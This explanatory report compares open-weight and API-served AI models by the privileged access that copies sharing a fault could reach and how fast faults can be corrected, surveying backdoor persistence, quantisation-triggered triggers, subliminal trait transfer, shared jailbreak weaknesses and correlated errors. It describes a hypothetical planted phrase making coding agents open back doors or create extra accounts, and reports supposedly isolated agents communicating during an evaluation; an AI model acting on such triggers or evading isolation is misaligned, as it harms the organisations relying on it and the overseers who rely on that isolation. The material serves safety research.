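# Open-weight and API-served AI models: shared faults, privileged access and the speed of correction

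## Open weights, API access and privileged footholds

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy, modify and run. An API-served model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on the computers of its provider or a partner. Customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for one program to make requests of another.

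Open-weight and API-served models can both be used in many organisations at once, and their weaknesses can spread with them. A shared fault is a disposition or weakness present in many copies of a model, so that the same trigger can produce the same bad behaviour in all of them. The harm depends on what those copies can access and how long they keep running with the fault. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore means asking which gives copies that share a fault more privileged access, and which allows the fault to be removed sooner. Neither answer is enough alone, because one kind could do badly on access and well on speed.

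### Downloading a model and renting one

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Running the model means doing arithmetic on an input with these numbers, which anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can do.

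"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Developers who release weights often withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions to the model's use. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama, which has a restrictive licence and was released without its training code. A company that downloads such a model can alter it freely but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and may have little information for tracing a fault to the data that caused it.

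Downloading an open-weight model is free or nearly free, and most of the cost comes from running it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and upkeep. It estimated the chip cost for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000. Small models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can run on a personal computer. An organisation without the hardware can rent machines from a cloud company and load the weights there, or use the model without holding the weights by paying an inference host, a company that runs models for customers.

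Renting an API-served model looks much the same to the customer, who sends text to someone else's machines and gets text back. The provider can check who its users are, limit how much they send, and block them. Solaiman and colleagues point out that it can also change the model behind the interface without notice, whereas a locally hosted model stays the same version until its owner replaces it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a served model (train it further on their own examples) but keep the resulting weights.

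### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when other software turns that text into actions. For example, a company might install a coding agent to maintain its online shop. The administrators create an account for the agent, issue an access key and give the account permission to write to the company's servers. An engineer asks the agent to repair a fault in the payment page. The agent program sends the model this request, along with a system prompt (standing instructions) and a list of available tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model returns a command as text. The program runs it on the server under the agent's account and sends the result back to the model, which returns the next command. This repeats until the repair is finished.

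The account is a privileged foothold, meaning access that lets a deployed agent act on an organisation's systems. This access comes from the company, not the model's weights, and the company could grant it equally to an agent built on a downloaded model or on one that runs in a provider's data centre. The foothold increases the harm a fault can do. A person can read and discard a bad answer in a chat window, but the same disposition could lead the coding agent to delete a customer database or write a security hole into the shop's software, perhaps before anybody looks.

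Anthropic sued the US Department of War (the Defense Department) and other agencies in 2026 over orders barring its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the facts neither side disputed that models like Claude can diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

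### Weights, serving software and credentials

People can intervene against a fault in the coding agent at three layers.

The deepest foothold is access to the weights. Whoever holds them can train the model further or replace it with another version, and only changing the weights removes the disposition itself. This is slower than patching ordinary software. The court found that, in Claude's case, a new model must be trained to replace the old one completely.

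The serving software around the weights includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the system prompt, and the routing that determines which version of a model handles a request. If researchers find that a certain phrase in a code file triggers the bad behaviour, the operator can block requests containing that phrase or route them to an older version, without retraining the model. The fault remains in the weights, and a differently worded trigger may still set it off. These safeguards also work only if whoever runs the model chooses to keep them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers can usefully release filters alongside open weights, but that users who hold the model can trivially switch them off.

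An organisation controls the credentials it gives an agent, so it can revoke them without anyone's permission, whether the model is open-weight or API-served. It can do this without knowing what is wrong with the model. The model may keep producing commands, but the servers will reject them. Revocation protects only the organisation that does it, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent used its write access to create a second account, administrators have to find and disable that account too.

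Federal agencies used a closely related power in 2026. On 27 February President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the court's account, the Office of Personnel Management announced the same day that it had blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week, while the Department of War gave its components 180 days. These dates are a poor guide to speed in an emergency, because the agencies were cutting off a whole model rather than one agent's key, and were obeying a political order rather than reacting to a fault. They do show that customers can stop using an API-served model without the provider's help, each on its own timetable.

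A contract can prohibit a use of a model but cannot itself block it. Anthropic's usage policy for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Licences on open weights have the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

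### Five ways to run the same agent

The company in the example could get the model for its coding agent in five ways. It can still revoke the agent's credentials in all of them, so the last column covers only the model itself.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who sees its traffic | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights run by the organisation itself | The organisation; the developer can only offer a new version | The organisation | The organisation |
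| Open weights at an inference host | The host, for the copies it runs | The organisation; the host, within its own rules | The host, for its customers; the organisation, for itself |
| API model bought directly | The provider | The organisation and the provider | The provider, for everyone; the organisation, for itself |
| API model bought through a cloud company | The developer supplies new versions; the operator of the service runs them | The organisation; the operator, which may be the cloud company or the developer | The operator and the developer; the organisation, for itself |
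| Closed weights on the organisation's own isolated network | The developer makes a new version; the organisation decides whether to install it | The organisation and any contractor running the system | The organisation or its contractor |

A company that hosts open-weight models can cut off a customer's access to them on its own machines. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a service called Bedrock that rents out models from many developers, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Under the rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the terms or ignores its enquiries. The same rules provide for keeping suspicious traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempt gpt-oss, so in this instance the open-weight models are monitored less closely. A customer who loses access on Bedrock can still run the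 same weights on another host.

When a customer buys an API model through a cloud company, who sees the traffic depends on the service. On Bedrock, AWS processes the requests to Claude. *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes another service for AWS customers, which Anthropic operates and for which it handles the data outside AWS's boundary. Anthropic also operates the service for Microsoft's customers, even when it runs on Microsoft's hardware, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* allows the company to review content that its safety systems flag.

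The terms can also change. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic before they could use it. Security analysts at Securosis objected in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that the neutral broker had become "a passthrough". AWS has since changed the rules. According to its *Data retention*, it keeps this traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review it, and does not pass it to Anthropic. If the shop's coding agent ran on Fable 5 through Bedrock and began to misbehave, Anthropic would be best placed to repair the weights but would not see the requests that triggered the misbehavior.

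The provider of a served model can cut off access to it, and a government can make the provider do so against its own judgement. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that day that it was removing both models for all users, including those who had bought access through a cloud company. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, and judged the one it had examined to be minor.

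Claude's weights are also closed on military systems, but Anthropic cannot control the model there. In April 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) the company's claim, in a court filing, that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. By August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the point as undisputed. Once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. A monitoring tool on these models scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. A corrected model would have to pass testing by cloud companies and the Pentagon before entering service.

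Google sells something similar to civilian customers. *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that Google had made its Gemini models generally available for air-gapped data centres, which are cut off from outside networks. Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI were among the first users. Google also offers a connected version, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes as running on Google-managed hardware inside the customer's building, so a system on the customer's premises may still be connected to Google.

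Whether a model's weights are open or closed determines who may hold a copy. Both kinds of model can be controlled centrally or locally, depending on who runs the copies. Correcting a fault in Claude on an isolated military network is therefore more like correcting one in a downloaded Llama than in Claude served by API. One important difference is that the developer of closed weights knows who received them and can send each recipient a replacement, while nobody has a full list of who downloaded an open model or can recall the copies.

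### Shared dispositions and shared control

Concentration of dispositions is easily confused with concentration of control. The first is the extent to which different organisations rely on models with the same fault. The second is the extent to which one party can change, watch or stop the copies those organisations use. Both are properties of the deployment base, meaning all the running copies and uses of a model across the organisations that rely on it. A control channel is a route by which one party can change, watch or stop many running copies.

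Suppose a thousand companies use the coding agent, all on the same weights, and a phrase planted in a popular code library makes it open a back door. All thousand are exposed. If each company has downloaded the weights, the repair takes a thousand separate decisions. If they use ten inference hosts, ten decisions might be enough, and if they all use a single API provider, it takes one. Dispositions are equally concentrated in all three cases, and only the concentration of control differs. If the companies were instead spread evenly over twenty unrelated models, the phrase might work on only a twentieth of them, regardless of who hosts the models.

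The question about access thus depends on the models' dispositions and the footholds that organisations have granted them. How quickly a fault is corrected depends largely on who controls the model, though an alert company can always revoke a key before its provider acts.

Central control carries risks, because a channel that can deliver a correction to a thousand companies can also deliver a new fault or an unwanted shutdown. The Department of War gave this as a reason for shunning Anthropic. An internal memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had any such channel into deployed military systems. Ordinary API customers do depend on such a channel, as Fable 5's users found in June. An organisation that runs a model on an isolated network avoids that risk but must install every correction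 itself.

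## How far copies of a model share the same faults

A phrase planted in a code library threatens a thousand companies at once only if their copies of the model respond to it similarly. Copies with identical weights respond most alike. Fine-tuning and compression change an inherited fault but don't reliably remove it, and distillation can carry a fault into a model with different weights. Separately trained models also sometimes fail on the same inputs.

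### Identical weights

A language model takes an input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The serving software picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Two copies with the same weights and the same input compute the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. Their answers can still differ because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, which is called sampling.

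Sampling gives little protection from a fault. Suppose the planted phrase makes the coding agent issue a harmful command 20% of the time. If the agents of a thousand companies each read the phrase once in the same context, about 200 will issue the command. If each agent reads it ten times, with an independent draw each time, about 890 will issue the command at least once.

In practice, copies of a model run in different contexts. One company's system prompt may tell the agent to ignore instructions in code comments, and another company may have given its agent no tool for running commands, so the agent can write a harmful command but not run it. Inference hosts also introduce differences. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and found a gap between the best and worst of 4.8 points on a composite quality score and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics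 test. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may compress a model without saying so. Other differences are harmless. *DiFR* (2025) found that hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a reference copy by varying amounts, and noted that a different chat template (the format in which software presents a conversation to the model) could be enough to cause this.

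*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. Its comparisons measure skill and fidelity, but they do not show how often a dangerous disposition appears on one host and not on another. Customers who use closed models through an API have even less information. The operators of compar:IA, for example, could not verify whether a closed model's answer came from the model alone or also from routing and filters around it.

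### What fine-tuning and compression do to a fault

A derivative starts with its parent's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts them, merging combines the weights of several models, and compression (usually quantisation) stores each weight less precisely. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that weaknesses therefore pass from parent to derivative but not back. It cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which adversarial prompts developed against a base model worked better on that model's derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models.

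Ordinary dispositions also follow the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with different pretrained bases on each other's instruction data and compared their cognitive biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data, and the same pattern appeared in community versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined the internal workings of Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model derived from Llama 3.1. Its specialist training had apparently concentrated a mechanism already present in Llama instead of building a new detector for suspicious commands.

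Hidden triggers allow a more exact test, because researchers can plant one and count how often it still works after further training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted triggers in three Qwen coding models, then trained them as a company unaware of the trigger might. At first the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. After fine-tuning on harmless software tasks, it worked on 8% of inputs in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. After subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Harmless tasks never include the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the response to it.

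Results for other triggers vary widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced a simple trigger's success rate to 0% in a small Qwen model and under 5% in a small Llama. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a different trigger still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. When Zhan and colleagues designed a trigger to withstand later training, it survived fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model at a rate of 74%. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model will therefore probably weaken a planted fault, but it cannot be sure of having removed it, especially if the fault was designed to last.

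Some faults lie dormant in the released file and appear only in modified copies. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that stayed inactive after light fine-tuning but switched on under 8-bit compression. According to *All-in-One* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can also activate a dormant fault, depending on the data. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) stresses that testing only the original file misses faults that compression triggers. This matters in practice because people quickly repackage new open models in compressed form, and *SilentCall* (2026) notes that many local users run those versions. Two companies could download what they think is the same model and find the fault active in only one of their copies.

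API-served models can also descend from open-weight models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Customers may struggle to find out which model a product is based on. Model-sharing platforms let developers name the base model, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* notes that the entry is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it.

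### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation can carry a fault between models that share no weights. If the teacher (the model that supplies the outputs) habitually writes a certain kind of insecure code, the student (the model trained on those outputs) learns to write it too. A fault can pass this way from an API-served model to an open one, where the API provider can no longer correct it. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) mentions community versions of open models from five developers that were further trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. Open models can also be teachers, as when DeepSeek distilled its R1 into Qwen and Llama models.

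Filtering out the insecure examples does not always work. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass through unrelated data in the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nature Asia reports the researchers' caution that preferences for animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones need further study.

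The usual explanation depends on teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose extra training then moves the teacher's weights slightly in the direction of liking owls. That shift slightly alters all of the teacher's outputs, including its numbers. When the student trains to reproduce the numbers, its weights tend to move in the same direction, and it picks up the preference. In a model with different weights, the same numbers correspond to different internal changes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It extracted the internal directions for ten traits and found that these directions helped most reliably in predicting text written by the same model.

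A shared starting point helps one model pass a preference to another through training data, but it is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. They counted the runs in which a student ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which are built differently, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

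An experiment with larger models found a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, which were written by a copy of the Qwen model that had been instructed to love cats. After training, the Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama model named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

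Companies mostly distil from text rather than numbers, so the weak results for numbers may understate the risk. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites Draganov and colleagues (2026), who found that natural-language text carried traits across model families, and Shah and colleagues (2026), who found that text influenced a different model more readily than numbers did. Testing a student only for its teacher's known traits may also miss the problem, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait can transfer more strongly than the teacher's own.

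On this evidence, two models derived from the same Llama base are more likely to pass hidden traits to each other than Claude and a Chinese open model are. Faults visible in the training text can pass between either pair.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

The extent to which open models have learned from American API models became a political question in 2026. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, Reuters (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of leading American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees this practice, known as distillation, as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar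 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Developers that spend less on computing have a motive to train on a stronger model's answers, which is one possible way to make up for the difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The scale of distillation seems to differ a great deal between companies. Anthropic has published figures on three Chinese developers' use of Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert examined them in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert expected DeepSeek's use to have a negligible effect on its next model and thought a small team there was probably responsible. Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude much more broadly, with over 3.4 million and over 13 million exchanges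 respectively.

Whether models share faults depends as much on what the developers copied as on how much they copied. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, which an agent needs to act through privileged access. If Claude had a fault in those skills, its answers could have contained it. Finding out whether a particular fault was copied requires testing the models themselves, because it can't be inferred from the number of exchanges or a gain in ability.

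### Systemic adversarial robustness

In October 2026 Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed systemic adversarial robustness, a measure of how far a group of models share weaknesses. It is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen fraction of the models, divided by the total number of models. A low value means a few inputs are enough to compromise many models. If no set of permitted inputs reaches the chosen fraction, the value is 1. By contrast, security tests usually report how often an attack succeeds against one model, or whether an attack on one model also works on another.

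For example, a pool of six models might be vulnerable to three harmful inputs. Input A compromises models 1, 2 and 3, input B compromises models 4, 5 and 6, and input C compromises models 2, 3, 4 and 5. An attacker needs only A and B to compromise all six, so the value is 2/6, or 0.33. C is enough to compromise at least four, so the value for that goal is 1/6, or 0.17. In a second pool of six models, where each input worked on just one model, compromising all six would take six inputs and the value would be 1. Testing each model separately would give the same result for both pools, since every model has an input that compromises it.

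Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, so the researchers used a greedy method. They searched for an input that compromises as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. In the example, this method would choose C first and then need both A and B to cover models 1 and 6, using three inputs when two are enough. The estimates are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that if every search is perfect, the greedy count is at most 1 + ln *n* times the true minimum, where *n* is the number of models to compromise. For six models, that factor is about 2.8. Real searches are imperfect to a degree that nobody can observe.

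They then tested language models on 100 kinds of harmful request, before and after distillation from common teachers. One pool had five Qwen models and a Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the average estimated number of inputs needed to compromise the whole pool, followed in brackets by that number divided by the pool size.

| Stage | Six-model pool | Eight-model pool |
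|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.26 (0.54) | 5.41 (0.68) |
| After distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 (0.51) | 4.07 (0.51) |
| After further distillation from Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.73 (0.29) | 3.82 (0.48) |

After both rounds, an attacker needed about half as many inputs as before for the six-model pool and 29% fewer for the eight-model pool. The round with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher accounted for most of the fall in the eight-model pool, and the round with Opus accounted for most of it in the six-model pool, so the results do not show that either teacher is consistently worse.

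Two results suggest that distillation made the models' weaknesses overlap more, rather than simply making each model easier to compromise. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%. The researchers also trained 20 image classifiers on handwritten digits labelled by a single teacher. The number of inputs needed fell substantially, with no noticeable rise in attack success against individual classifiers.

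It is less clear how much of this comes from having the same teacher. All of the language-model experiments used DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus or both, and none had a comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher. According to the appendix, the six-model pool started from base models without safety training, so the fall in that pool is not evidence that distillation undid their safeguards. The tests concerned answers to harmful requests, and an agent's misuse of its credentials could follow a different pattern.

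### Correlated errors and the choice of baseline

Models can also make the same mistakes without an attacker. This is a particular problem when one model checks another's work, as when a company has a second agent review the coding agent's changes. Suppose half of all tasks are hard. On hard tasks the coding agent introduces a flaw 20% of the time and the reviewer misses half of all flaws, while on easy tasks neither makes mistakes. Averaged over all tasks, the coding agent's flaw rate is 10% and the reviewer's miss rate is 25%. Multiplying the two predicts that a flaw will escape in 2.5% of tasks, but the true figure is 5%, because both agents fail on the same half. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this as a formula:

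P(escape) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two error rates rise and fall together across tasks. Ghanem argues that sharing a base model, training data or a provider can increase it, even if the organisations responsible for the two agents are completely independent.

Models that share no weights can still share faults if they were trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses models trained on a single dataset that happens to lack some rare kind of case. If one case in a thousand is of that kind, a random sample of a thousand has about a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on such a sample may then fail on those cases, and retraining from a different random start does not supply the missing information.

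But the two agents in the example could fail together without a common origin if their tasks were hard for both. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises an objection to much of the research on correlated errors on this basis. Researchers must decide how much agreement to expect from independent models before they can say that models agree too much. Earlier studies based this expectation mainly on each model's accuracy. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement among 72 models on the HELM benchmark shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

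The amount of excess agreement found also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because questions that all the models got wrong simply looked hard. The excess appeared once they added models from other developers that had answered those questions correctly. A benchmark with too little variety among its models can therefore miss the faults they share.

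A high correlation between models' errors can mean little without a suitable baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older API models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The three models may well have the same biases, but a correlation of 0.77 does not establish that.

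Some findings hold up despite the objection about baselines. Among 451 mostly open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor type of question could explain. The clusters appeared to follow the models' provenance, such as a common contributor, model family or development process. The experiments on hidden triggers and subliminal learning are also less open to the objection, because they compare models with and without a known fault or trait and need no assumption about how often independent models agree. The distillation results avoid the baseline problem by comparing the same pools before and after training, though other pools might give different numbers.

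A company can largely estimate its exposure to shared faults without knowing what causes them. If a coding agent and its reviewer both miss a flaw, the flaw stays in the company's software whatever the reason. The cause matters when the company looks for a remedy, because replacing the reviewer with an unrelated model may help if the agent and reviewer inherited the same weakness, but will do little if the task itself is hard.

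### Common dispositions and communication between copies

Copies of a model can misbehave together without exchanging messages. If a thousand isolated agents read the same planted phrase, each can respond to it independently, and the result may look like coordination from outside. Agents with no fault in common can also spread harmful behaviour by communicating, for example when one writes a bad instruction into a file that the others read. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two risks separately, as correlated weaknesses among similar models and failures of communication between agents.

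Copies of a model can share dispositions and also influence one another through messages. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation. Copies of one model may tend to use a communication channel in similar ways, but what they do also depends on the messages they receive.

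An investigator can run copies in isolation on the original input to tell whether a shared fault or messages between agents caused the misbehavior. If the copies still misbehave, cutting the connections between agents will not be enough, and the operator has to block the trigger or change the model. If they behave normally, the messages are the more likely cause, and new copies with different weights could still read the same bad instructions.

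## Which arrangement puts more privileged access behind one model

Comparing the privileged access behind API-served and open-weight models takes a number for how much of it one fault could reach. The organisations that a single fault could affect together form a correlated block. To find its size, add up the organisations that use a lineage (a base model together with everything derived from it), and give each one a weight:

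block size = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The sum has one term for each of the *n* organisations. Here *p* is the privilege an organisation's agents hold, and *s* is the chance that the fault survives local changes such as fine-tuning, compression or a strict system prompt.

The privilege weights are judgements. An agent that can run commands on a company's main servers might count as 1, an agent that can only read documentation as 0.1, and a chat window with no tools as 0. If three companies each use the model in a different one of these ways, and the fault has a 90% chance of surviving in each, the block is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.99. Together, the three companies count for about as much as one company that lets the model run commands on its main servers.

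The block size is an average, so it can hide the worst case. Suppose 100 organisations give an open-weight model equal privilege, and a fault in the model has a 60% chance of surviving in any copy they use. If each organisation fine-tunes its own copy, about 60 of them will probably keep the fault. If they all rent the same compressed copy from one inference host, there is a 60% chance that all 100 have the fault and a 40% chance that none do. The block size is 60 in both cases.

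### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and every organisation's agents have a privilege weight of 1. On the API side, 400 organisations use the same snapshot (one fixed version of a served model). They cannot alter the model's weights, but a few have system prompts or filters that happen to stop the fault, so it survives in 95% of the organisations. The block is 400 × 0.95 = 380.

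On the open-weight side, half of the 300 organisations use models from one lineage. A shared fault survives fine-tuning and compression in 60% of those organisations' models, so the largest block is 150 × 0.6 = 90 organisations. The other 150 use various other lineages and form smaller blocks.

The API block is therefore about 4.2 times as large. The table changes the inputs to see which changes reverse the order.

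| Change to the example | API block | Largest open-weight block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 90 |
| The fault survives in every open-weight copy | 380 | 150 |
| All 300 open-weight organisations use one lineage | 380 | 180 |
| Both of the changes above | 380 | 300 |
| Open-weight agents hold five times as much privilege | 380 | 450 |
| 1,400 organisations use open weights, half of them on one lineage | 380 | 420 |
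| API customers divide evenly among five snapshots, and only one has the fault | 76 | 90 |

Even together, higher survival and a single dominant lineage do not reverse the order, because only 300 organisations use open weights. The open-weight block becomes the larger one if its agents hold more than 4.2 times as much privilege, if more than 633 organisations use the main lineage, or if fewer than 95 API customers use the faulty snapshot. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a provider's snapshots may descend from the same base and have the same fault.

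Agents running on open-weight models could plausibly have more privileged access than those running on API models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, security and control over implementation among the reasons for adopting open models. A hospital or bank might use an API model for routine programming and a downloaded one for systems it considers too sensitive to expose to an outside company. The agents with the most dangerous access would then run on open weights, even if there were few of them.

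If the open lineage had picked up the fault from the API model through distillation, one trigger could reach both groups, and the two blocks would merge into one block of 470.

### Why downloads, tokens and revenue mislead

Companies rarely publish what their agents are allowed to do, so most comparisons of AI models rely on downloads, tokens or revenue. Any of these can be high for a model that has little privileged access.

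Download counts don't show how many machines run a model or whether an agent uses it. One company's automated build system might download the same weights every night, while another company downloads them once and copies them to a thousand machines. The number of available models is no better a guide. The Open Source Initiative, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the total at more than two million on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, but that total does not group derivatives by lineage. Grouping them would rely on the optional, unverified base-model labels described earlier, so a count of derivatives per lineage would also be doubtful.

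Tokens measure how much text a model processes, not how much access it has. A shop's customer-service bot may process millions of tokens a day with access only to the returns policy, while an agent that changes the administrators' passwords once a month needs very few. Growth in tokens can also come from outside the workplace. Vercel, which sells a gateway for sending requests to many models, found that DeepSeek's rise on the gateway in July was concentrated in consumer-facing work.

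Revenue depends heavily on price. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual report on business use of AI, puts open models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. A Chinese news account of the report, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would make up about 4% of spending, so price alone can explain the gap. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines pays no per-token fee and may not appear in such figures.

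A single company's share varies just as much depending on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in June.

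Revenue also comes mostly from a few customers. The payments company Ramp tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, its economist Kharazian (2026) estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, about 600 times the $16.32 spent at the median firm, but nothing suggests that agents at the top firms hold 600 times as much privilege.

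### How many businesses use each API provider

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The report draws on a September survey of about 400 US decision-makers. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the result.

In January, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI, published a survey with a different result. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had about 56% of spending on AI models in the survey. In both surveys, a company the investor had backed came first. The surveys were eight months apart and covered different kinds of company and spending,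 so this doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to prefer a third source.

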